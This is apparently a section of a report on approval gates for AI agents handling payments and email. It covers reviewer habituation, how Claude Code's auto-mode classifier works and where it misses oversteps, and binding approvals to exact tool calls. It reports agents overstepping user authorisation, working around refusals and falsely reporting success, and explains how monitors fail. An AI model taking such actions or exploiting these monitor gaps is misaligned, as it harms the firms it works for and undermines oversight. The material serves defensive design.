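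For the email, suppose the agent has also attached a file, and the firm has a rule against showing one supplier what it pays another. The poor request is again a message from the agent:

> **Email Harlow Print?** I'll tell them that we have paid and attach the payment details for their records.

The good request shows what is in the file and where it came from.

| Part | What the reviewer sees | Source |
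|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Pay Harlow Print's March invoice and let them know" | User's message |
| Firm's rule | "Never show a supplier what we pay anyone else" | Standing instructions |
| Recipient | Harlow Print's accounts address, with no copies or blind copies | Tool call, supplier record |
| Message | "We have paid your March invoice of €4,180. Details attached." | Tool call |
| Payment status | The bank accepted the order at 10:41 | The firm's bank |
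| Attachment | march-payments.pdf, two pages, which the reviewer can open | Tool call |
| Combined effect | The file lists payments to 13 other suppliers, and this email would send it to Harlow Print | Record of the agent's steps, supplier list |
| Can't be undone | The firm can't recall the email after it leaves | Email system |
| Unknown | How many people read mail sent to this address | Harlow Print's server did not answer |
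| Agent's explanation, not checked | "The attachment will help them match the payment to the invoice." | Agent |

The agent's description in the poor request is true, because the file does contain the payment details, and Harlow Print may well want them for its records. But the agent exported the firm's whole payment list for March, so sending the file would break the firm's rule even if the email and the address were both approved. The reviewer can see this only because the good request shows the rule, the contents of the file and the recipient together.

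The poor request also paraphrases the message. The good one shows the full text, so the user can catch anything they wouldn't want to send, and lists any hidden recipients. The payment status supports the sentence "We have paid". If the firm had approved the payment and the email together and the bank had then rejected the payment, the email would have been false. The software should therefore prepare this request only after the bank has accepted the order.

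The request can't show that 46 people would read the email, but the word "unknown" gives the reviewer another reason to refuse the email and ask the agent to send the notice without the attachment. The 46 readers would then learn that the firm had paid Harlow Print, but nothing about the other 13 suppliers.

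## How well reviewers catch errors

A reviewer who notices that the attachment lists 13 other suppliers must still refuse the email to stop the error. A firm's approval records don't show how often its reviewers catch errors, because careful and careless approvals look the same in them. To measure the catch rate, the firm has to plant errors in some requests and count the refusals.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

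A study Anthropic published in August 2026 tested whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose.

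Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which determines the other figures in the table.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
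| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Having them check commands after the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a second reviewer as inattentive as these testers adds almost nothing.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The likely explanation is habituation, the fading of attention over many similar requests. Part of the drop could also arise because testers who approve everything get through more prompts and may be overrepresented late in long sessions. Whatever the cause, the lower catch rate raises the smallest loss worth asking about from about €390 to about €1,330 under the expected-loss rule, assuming a 1% error rate and a cost of €0.67 per question.

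Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because flagged sessions are not typical and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

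### Why people reject plans more often than prompts

In everyday use, people reject only 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone doesn't show that they are careless, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. A reviewer can approve almost everything and still catch most errors. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests, yet denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped. The evidence of carelessness comes from the planted commands, which every tester should have refused.

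Claude Code can also present a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of plans. Anthropic cites this as evidence that people scrutinise some kinds of request more than others. The figure shows that users are willing to reject plans, but it doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch, because nobody has established which plans were bad. Someone may reject a sound plan because they have a better idea or want to add a detail, and asking for a new plan takes little effort. A user may also reject a plan for a trivial reason and miss a serious flaw in it.

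Plans probably get more attention than permission prompts because they are less frequent and concern the goal of the work, which the user knows more about than the agent does. A researcher could test whether this attention leads people to catch more errors by planting the same mistake in a plan and in a permission prompt.

### From coding commands to payments and email

The 13.6% catch rate comes from Anthropic's test of its own product, in which testers reviewed coding commands and had nothing of their own at stake. A firm can't assume that its bookkeeper will catch the same share of wrong payments.

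The bookkeeper may understand every word of a request such as "€4,180 to Harlow Print" and still miss an error, because a payment to the wrong account looks much like a payment to the right one. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, although commands can be harder to read than payment requests.

Having something at stake should make people more careful. A tester who approves a bad command in someone else's test environment loses nothing, while the firm's owner could lose €4,180. An employee who approves the firm's payments has more at stake than the tester but less than the owner.

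Anthropic also benefits when customers let its agent work without interruption. It reports that business users in auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. The outside vendor's role makes miscounting less likely, but a different set of dangerous commands could have changed both catch rates.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to the firm's situation. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them. A group of 34 people who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

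In this group, 35.3% approved $12 travel insurance that nobody had asked for, 32.4% approved a $25 airport lounge pass, and 20.6% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Most (88.2%) also approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. Many users would welcome such a call, so some of these approvals were probably not mistakes.

The group's catch rate was more than four times that of Anthropic's testers, but the task was easier in some ways. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so people had frequent reminders to be careful, and 18 requests may be too few for people to habituate much. People could also spot the problem by comparing the action with the task. Someone who refuses a lounge pass because nobody asked for it could still approve a payment of €4,810 for an invoice of €4,180. On the other hand, no real money was at stake in this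 experiment either.

The wording of the request also matters. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues refused between 45% and 76% of unsafe requests, depending on what the screen showed. Because this range is so wide, a firm would do better to measure how often its own reviewers catch errors. Its software could occasionally show a reviewer a payment with a planted error, such as a wrong amount, and make sure the payment can't run even if the reviewer approves it. The firm should tell its staff about these tests, which may also keep them more alert.

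### Does attention decline over months?

An employee may approve an agent's work for years, far longer than a session of a few hours. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first.

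An alternative explanation is that the code improved. The agents received updates during the study, and better code deserves more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly.

The paper still gives several reasons to suspect habituation. The size of the submissions hardly changed, so shorter submissions don't explain the rise in approval. Approval rose more with each reviewer's experience than with the date. Reviewers also weren't becoming more lenient towards everyone. In the same projects, the approval rate for agents' code rose from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% in July, while the rate for people's code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

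The same contrast could arise if the agents' code improved while the human programmers' code did not. Reviewers also gain experience over time, so the effects of experience and calendar time are hard to separate. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suspect that the code waited longer in a queue and that people spent less time reading it, but their data don't include reading time. The study suggests possible habituation, but it is much weaker evidence than the planted commands.

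*Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and the same share said they skim them. A fifth (20.6%) approve by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

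These are self-reports, so the true figures may be higher. But 76.6% of the practitioners also said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Another safeguard is to refuse access entirely, and 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to their email or other personal information.

Experience can also give people good reasons to trust an agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on an earlier Anthropic study, notes that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and grant it more autonomy as they gain experience. An employee who has seen an agent pay 300 invoices correctly has reason to spend less time checking the next one, but may then miss an error if that invoice looks just like the others.

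### When a better display adds confidence

Clearer information should help inattentive reviewers, but it can also reassure them when they are wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, Microsoft's browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

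In the first study, participants used the existing display, a long record of the agent's steps with summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated the child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

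The second study tested shorter summaries. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the gap may be partly due to differences in task difficulty. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a reasonable process and still get a wrong result, for example by opening the right invoice, finding the right supplier and misreading the total.

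The third study combined the checklist with links to the evidence. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly, compared with 72.9% using the old display, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. They took an average of 230 seconds to find an error, compared with 271 using the old display. But they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

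The tick marks may have contributed to this false confidence. If the agent's record wrongly stated that it had met a requirement, the new display showed a green tick next to that requirement. An approval request for a payment could have the same flaw. The note "Same as the invoice total" is useful if software has compared the two numbers, but harmful if it only repeats the agent's claim. The participants were also checking finished answers and had about five minutes for each, far longer than most people spend on a payment.

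### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

Automated reviewers don't get tired, but they have other weaknesses. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode runs tools without review if they only read or search, or if a narrow rule set by the user covers them. It also skips review for edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. A classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside services, so it would normally review a payment or an email.

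The classifier is a language model that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the agent can't sway it by writing that the user "implicitly approved" an action earlier. Software removes tool results from its input mainly because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions.

The classifier then works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run at once. If the first stage flags an action, the classifier reviews the same material again in the second stage, this time reasoning step by step. It checks the action against more than 20 rules about what to block, then a list of exceptions, then what the user asked for, and only after these checks can it block the action.

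Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. That trade-off makes sense for an agent that issues hundreds of commands a day, because a false alarm rate of 8.5% would interrupt it constantly. A firm that makes 100 payments a month might prefer to send every flagged payment to a person. If the first-stage rates held for payments, this would add eight or nine reviews a month, cost about €6, and avoid more than half of the misses.

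The 17% is also based on only about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes oversteps that nobody noticed.

When Anthropic removes tool results, it also removes facts that a reviewer of payments would need. Its engineers give the example of an agent that cancels a job by its number. If the user never mentioned the number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. The same would be true of Harlow Print's account number. The classifier would see an instruction to pay the March invoice and a tool call paying €4,810, but not the invoice, so it couldn't notice the error.

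A developer can give the reviewer some of these facts while still withholding the agent's prose. Anthropic now shows the classifier the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved programming work. A payment tool could likewise check the payee, the amount and possible duplicates, and give the results to an automated reviewer. Wu and colleagues also ran a test on 682 programming tasks with a risk of harm. When the reviewer saw each command's observed effects, 6.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% under six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode, with an OpenAI model as its classifier.

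### Consent stretched beyond what the user said

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined happened because the classifier wrongly concluded that the user had permitted the action, not because it lacked facts. The request to "clean up" a code change is one example. In other cases, the classifier treated an earlier approval of a similar action as a general rule. Anthropic's engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

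The classifier already has instructions to treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared system, picked the job with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. The user had authorised deleting one particular job, and this one might have been someone else's.

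*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests written so that the user's goal was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the acceptable risk was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because agents often made the change by editing a project file, which the classifier doesn't review. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did review, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

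The requests were deliberately ambiguous, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has changed auto mode since the team published the result in April, but it still suggests that a catch rate measured on clear cases will be too optimistic for vague instructions, which are common in office work. For example, a user who says "let them know" has plainly authorised an email to Harlow Print but not an attached list of the firm's payments, though a reviewer could easily see the attachment as part of letting them know. Similarly, a user who approves the March payment hasn't approved the one for April.

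People also approve actions they earlier said they would never allow. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants about some of the actions they would later see. In one group, participants faced 56 decisions about actions they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them. Past approvals are therefore a poor guide to what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns developers not to build systems that learn permissions from repeated clicks on "allow", since those clicks may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

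Refusals can be ambiguous too. One practitioner in that study refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and tried another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. If the firm's reviewer refuses the email to Harlow Print, the agent might remove the attachment or paste the same list into the message. The reviewer should therefore be able to give a reason, such as "don't send any other supplier's payments", and the software should keep applying it to later requests.

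### Replacing human approval or asking less often

OpenAI and Anthropic argue that an automated reviewer should replace routine human approval. Trębacz and colleagues point out that frequent prompts lead people to turn the checks off, write overly broad rules, or approve commands they don't understand. In their illustration of OpenAI's internal use, 720 of every 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automated reviewer denied seven of those 720. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven, and the other three led to a question for the user.

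Without an automated reviewer, an agent's actions often go unreviewed. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Zhong and colleagues found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files, and in 80 of these the user had set the agent to proceed without asking.

The other position is that people review badly because they get too many requests with too little information, so developers should ask less often and improve the remaining requests. The drop from 17% to 5% within a session supports asking less often, and the results of Hossain and colleagues support improving the requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends making important actions easier to review and showing whether the user can undo them.

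But people don't automatically make better decisions when they are asked to approve fewer actions. Yan compared people who were asked about every action with two groups who received fewer requests. In one group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the user. In the other, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

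| Who decides | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model first, then user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User's own rules, then user | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, and users approved nearly half of them. The people who set their own rules did worst, approving two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment can't show why they approved so many. A day of 18 actions may also be too short to show the benefit of fewer interruptions. Still, a firm can't count on reviewers becoming more careful just because it sends them fewer requests. Each remaining request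 needs to explain why the software stopped that action.

The two positions conflict less over payments than over coding commands. Ordinary code can compare an amount with an invoice or look for a duplicate more reliably than a person or a language model. An automated reviewer can check at any hour, without fatigue, for actions that go beyond the instruction. The person then handles only a few large or unusual payments and questions that only someone at the firm can answer, such as whether the brochures arrived. The firm can reasonably expect someone who checks only five payments a week to open each invoice.

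When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said the change was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. In August, after the study with the testers, it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI also cautions that its automated reviewer does not guarantee security.

By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The safety figures published with the announcement all come from Claude Code. A firm that connects its bank or email account to one of these apps should therefore find out which actions still require a person's approval, and add its own approval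 step for large payments.

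## Executing exactly what was approved

After a reviewer approves the Harlow Print payment, the software still has to make that payment and no other. The agent might send a different call, the facts might change while the request waits, or a dropped connection might lead the software to pay twice. Binding makes an approval valid only for the exact tool call the reviewer saw. This prevents the first problem, but the other two need separate checks.

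### A procedure in seven steps

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a separate program, not the agent, should carry out irreversible actions, and only after checking a stored approval record. The steps below adapt this design to a payment or an email.

1. Freeze the tool call. The software saves the complete call, with every argument, before it shows the reviewer anything. For an email, it also saves a copy of each attachment. Otherwise, the agent could replace march-payments.pdf with another file of the same name after the reviewer has opened it.
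2. Compute a digest of the saved call. A digest, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from data, and in practice any change to the data gives a different code. Without it, the approval record might state only that someone approved "a payment to Harlow Print", which fits €4,810 as well as €4,180.
3. Record the approval, with the digest, the reviewer's name, the time and an expiry time, and mark it for single use. Without an expiry time, an approval from Monday could release a payment on Friday. Without single use, one approval could cover two payments of €4,180.
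4. Recheck the facts that the approval depends on, such as whether the invoice is still unpaid. If the software skips this step, it won't notice that the bookkeeper has paid by hand in the meantime.
5. Execute the saved call, after comparing its digest with the one in the approval record. If the software instead tells the agent to go ahead, the model has to write the call again, and it may write a different one or none at all.
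6. Send an idempotency key with the call. This is a unique label that lets the bank recognise a repeated request and return the earlier result instead of paying again. Suppose the bank makes the payment, but the connection drops before its answer arrives. The software can't tell whether the payment went through, and without a key, a retry could send another €4,180.
7. Keep the receipt, including the amount and account number that the bank recorded. Without it, the firm knows that someone approved the payment but not whether it happened, so the agent can't safely write "We have paid" to Harlow Print.

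The software should put the call into a standard form before computing the digest. Two programs can write the same call with its fields in a different order, which would otherwise change the digest and block a correct payment. UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol for purchases by agents, requires a published standard for this.

Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the idempotency key from the approval record. This is safer than deriving it from the call alone, because a firm may owe a supplier the same amount twice, and if the two calls were identical, the bank would treat the second payment as a retry. The key works only if the bank supports it. If it doesn't, the software should look up the payment before retrying.

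Only the program that executes the call should have access to the bank account. If the agent also has the login details, it can pay without any approval record. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents often run commands with access to the user's own login details.

Their design has had little testing. The team's software correctly accepted or rejected all 999 artificial workflow plans, some of which lacked a required approval. The researchers also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past decisions about code, translations and writing suggestions. But they have not compared the design with an approval system in everyday use. A valid record also can't show that the reviewer decided correctly.

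### How agent frameworks pause and resume

Frameworks, the ready-made software developers use to build agents, already handle some of these steps. Letta's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) tools* describes a framework that pauses when the agent calls a tool that needs approval, and returns the tool's name, its exact arguments and an identifier for the call. The developer's software sends back the reviewer's decision with the same identifier. If the reviewer approves, the framework runs the call and gives the agent the result.

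If the reviewer refuses, the agent gets an error message with the reviewer's reason. In Letta's example, an agent asks to delete all the test data in a database. The reviewer refuses and tells it to delete only records older than 30 days. The agent writes a new call, which pauses for approval again.

The identifier shows which call the reviewer approved, but unlike a digest, it doesn't depend on the call's contents, so it would still match if a fault changed the saved arguments.

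Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes a similar pause in another framework. The agent stops with an interrupt, the developer's software shows the interrupt to a person, and the agent resumes when it receives the person's answer and the interrupt's identifier. The developer can save the session during the pause, so the person doesn't have to answer immediately.

Strands also has an optional trust mode. A reviewer who answers "trust" approves the current call and all later calls to the same tool in that session, whatever their arguments. If the firm enabled it for its payment tool, a reviewer who trusted the €4,180 payment to Harlow Print would also approve a later €9,000 payment to a stranger. Developers can exclude individual tools from trust mode, and should do so for payments and emails.

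The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises limiting any standing approval to a specific command, resource or form of arguments. It adds that riskier operations should either not qualify for standing approval or need reconfirmation at set intervals.

Data from Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that even careful reuse of approvals can go wrong. The researchers simulated a system that reused an earlier decision whenever a new request matched an old one on certain features. For writing suggestions, the match covered only the preceding text and the prompt. Reuse would have avoided 72.0% of reviews, but in about 38% of those cases the person's actual decision differed from the reused one. For code changes, the match covered the whole change and its test results, and the system could have reused a decision in only 0.9% of cases.

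Neither framework's guide covers approval expiry, rechecking facts or idempotency keys, so the firm's developer would have to add them.

### Approved actions that never run

An approval system can also fail by not carrying out what the reviewer approved. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) tested for this and for actions that ran despite a refusal. The researchers wrote 100 customer-service cases for a simulated shop, with actions such as cancelling an order or changing an address. Three models went through each case twice, once with the action approved and once with it refused. The researchers checked the shop's records rather than relying on the agents' reports.

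The agents completed 293 of the 300 approved operations, and the other seven went unfinished for several reasons. The agents carried out none of the 300 refused operations, but with only 100 refusals per model, the true rate at which any one model carries out refused operations could still be as high as 3.7%.

| Model | Unfinished | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 4 of 100 | Confused the address in the customer's profile with the one on the order |
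| | | Made one approved cancellation but asked again about another approved action |
| | | Reopened two address changes that the user had already approved |
| | | Found a price difference on an exchange and asked for confirmation |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 of 100 | Asked for further confirmation (two cases) |
| | | Lost track of an approved exchange during a delay |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 100 | |

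In these tests, the model itself had to issue the approved call. Software that executed a saved call would probably have avoided most of the failures, because it wouldn't have relied on the model to reproduce what the user had approved. But it might have gone ahead with the exchange without reporting the price difference, unless it rechecked the price first.

Frameworks can lose approved actions too. When Deng and colleagues gave Google's Agent Development Kit two approvals in one reply, it carried out only one of the actions, in all three tasks and with all three models. It carried out both when the approvals came in separate replies. The CrewAI framework failed to resume 336 of 672 approved actions after pauses in workflows with parallel or branching steps. The researchers chose these situations to expose faults, so the figures don't show how often frameworks lose approved actions in everyday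 use.

A lost approval could lead the firm to pay twice. A user who sees that Harlow Print hasn't received its money may ask the agent to pay again and then approve the new request. If the original payment was only late, both payments will go through, because the new approval has its own idempotency key. The software should find out what happened to the earlier payment before it requests another approval.

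The models never carried out a refused action in the main test, but some ordinary workflow software did. Deng and colleagues tested 59 comparable public workflows for n8n, an automation tool, and four carried out the action after a rejection. Three never checked the reviewer's answer. The fourth followed its path for rejected requests but then recorded the status as "Approved". A firm can look for such faults by rejecting a harmless test request and checking that nothing happens.

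### Calls that change on the way

Even if the software starts with the right call, other programs may alter it before it takes effect. A shell command, for example, passes through several layers of software before it runs, and each may interpret quotation marks, backslashes or line breaks in its own way. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) measured such changes. The researchers collected 47,828 shell calls from 261 working sessions by six developers at one company, all on Windows. They then sent the recorded commands through the same layers, but replaced the final program with one that only reported what it received.

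They focused on 11,982 exposed calls, which contained features that these layers can alter, such as code, escape sequences (characters with a special meaning) or long text. Claude Code's Bash tool changed the meaning of 902 of its 7,491 exposed calls, or 12.0%. Across all exposed calls, including those made through another command tool, 10.0% changed meaning, which is about 2.5% of all calls in the study.

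Many of these changes caused no visible error. The software had merged pairs of backslashes in 663 calls that ran, and 535 of them (80.7%) ran the wrong action without reporting a problem. In a separate test, 13 models wrote correct commands to save a code change with a message containing quotation marks, but only one of 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent wrongly reported success.

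A different action may therefore run even after a reviewer has read the exact call and the software has confirmed its digest. The digest shows only that the call was intact when the software checked it. The software should make this check as late as possible and then pass the call on in a form that later programs won't reinterpret. Yang and colleagues built a tool that does this for shell commands, for example by putting the command in a file. The tool refuses to run any command it can't deliver intact.

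The 12.0% rate does not apply to payments. A payment tool usually sends the amount and account number to the bank as separate fields, with no shell in between, and neither field contains quotation marks or backslashes. The rate also covers only the calls most at risk, made with one tool on Windows. On Linux, all 4,012 commands from nine developers arrived unchanged.

Values passed in separate fields can still be altered. Yang and colleagues also sent values full of special characters to four tool servers that receive their inputs this way. On each operating system, one of the four altered a value and reported success. The text of an email is more likely than a payment to contain such characters. The firm can catch a changed payment by comparing the bank's receipt with the approved call. If it has scheduled the payment for a later day, it may still have time to cancel.

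### Bank codes for one amount and one payee

European banks already bind approvals to payments. Under the EU's payment directive, a bank must generally use strong customer authentication when a customer pays online. The bank checks at least two of three things: something only the customer knows, such as a password; something only they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint.

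The EU's technical standards for these checks, which have applied since September 2019, add a rule called dynamic linking. The bank must show the customer the amount and the payee, and the resulting authentication code is valid only for that amount and payee. The bank may accept each code only once.

Suppose the firm's owner confirms a payment of €4,180 to Harlow Print in the bank's app. If the agent then changes the amount to €4,810, the bank must reject the code. The owner also sees the amount and payee from the bank rather than from the agent. But the code doesn't have to cover the reason for the payment, so it would remain valid if the agent put the wrong invoice number in the payment reference.

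Banks may skip strong authentication for some payments, such as those to payees on a customer's list of trusted beneficiaries. If Harlow Print is on the list, the bank might not ask the owner to confirm the payment, and the firm would then have to rely on its own approval gate.

### One purchase or permission within limits

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies a similar idea to purchases by agents and can cover the goods as well as the price. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates version 0.2 to 28 April 2026. Google is donating the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards.

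AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is based on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what an agent may do. The seller receives a Checkout Mandate for the purchase, and the companies that process the payment receive a Payment Mandate. Both contain a digest of the seller's signed checkout, so neither matches a different order.

A mandate can cover one specific purchase (closed) or set limits for purchases the agent may make later (open). AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the possible limits.

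| | User approves a closed mandate | User approves an open mandate |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | The final order, payee and amount | Limits such as allowed payees, an amount range, a total budget, frequency and dates |
| Who signs the final purchase | The user | The agent |
| In the example | Pay Harlow Print €4,180 for this order | Pay Harlow Print up to €5,000 a month, at most 12 times |
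| What happens to a payment of €4,810 | It doesn't match the mandate, so it fails | It is within the limits, so it passes |

In both cases, the user approves the mandate on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code, not a language model. For an open mandate, the user also authorises the agent's digital key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it uses this key to sign a closed mandate and presents both mandates.

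The companies that receive the mandates must check the purchase against every limit. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, they must treat a limit their software doesn't recognise as a failed check and return a signed receipt whether they accept or reject the mandate. If a seller can't verify a limit, the agent can ask the user to approve the exact purchase.

An open mandate is also vulnerable to duplicate purchases. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* forbids an agent from creating overlapping mandates until it has a receipt showing that its earlier attempt failed. This rule depends on the agent's software to follow it. A budget limit is a further check, but only if someone keeps a running total of past payments.

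A user who approves an open mandate hasn't seen any of the purchases it will cover. The mandate in the table allows 12 payments of up to €5,000, so one approval could release as much as €60,000. A firm should judge the approval by the largest loss its limits allow, not by the size of a typical invoice.

Limits are also easy to set wrongly. The specification defines the amounts in a range limit as whole numbers of cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. If the firm's software and the payment company's followed different conventions, the limit could be 100 times too high or too low.

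AP2 doesn't yet suit the Harlow Print payment. The current version supports card payments, and real-time bank transfers are planned for later. AP2 also requires the seller to sign a digital checkout, but Harlow Print has only sent an invoice.

### A corrected invoice after approval

Suppose the reviewer approves the payment of €4,180 at 10:40, and the firm sends its approved payments to the bank at noon. At 11:15, Harlow Print replies with a corrected invoice for €3,960, because it had charged for too many brochures.

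The saved call hasn't changed. The digest still matches, the approval hasn't expired, and an authentication code for €4,180 would still be valid. If the software checks only these, the firm overpays by €220. This is state drift, which the software can catch only by rechecking the facts.

| Change after approval | Digest check | Recheck of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent raises the amount to €4,810 | Stops the payment | Not needed |
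| Harlow Print corrects the invoice to €3,960 | Lets it through | Stops it, if the software looks for a newer invoice |
| The bookkeeper pays the invoice by hand | Lets it through | Stops it, if the bookkeeper has recorded the payment |

To catch the correction, the software must record which invoice the reviewer saw and check for a newer one just before noon. A simpler rule is to hold the payment if Harlow Print has sent any message since the approval. A thank-you note will sometimes delay a payment, but someone can read it in a few seconds.

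The software should cancel the old approval, run the checks again and send a new request, rather than let the agent change the amount to €3,960. The new figure may be right, but the corrected invoice could also contain a different account number, which the reviewer has never seen. The new request can show that the amount is €220 lower than the one approved at 10:40 and that the account number is the same.

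Deng and colleagues' banking tests show what can happen without a recheck. In one test, the user approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance too far, but the approved transfer still ran in all four cases with each of the three models. In another test, the user withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one instead. The framework carried out the old transfer before it processed the user's message, again in all four cases with each model. The software's recheck therefore has to include the user's conditions, and a withdrawal has to cancel the approval record directly, because a transfer can run before the framework processes a message to the agent.

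With AP2, the seller would do part of this check. It compares the Checkout Mandate with its current version of the order before taking the payment, so Harlow Print's system could reject the old total. With a bank transfer, Harlow Print cannot object until the money arrives. If it sends the correction at 12:05, after the bank has received the payment order, the recheck will have happened too early to catch it, and the firm has to ask for its €220 back.

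## When an approved action has the wrong outcome

Harlow Print's late correction costs the firm €220 even though the reviewer was careful and the software paid exactly what they approved. The firm can probably recover that money, but other errors are harder to fix, and some would not have shown up in any approval request.

### How an approved action can still be wrong

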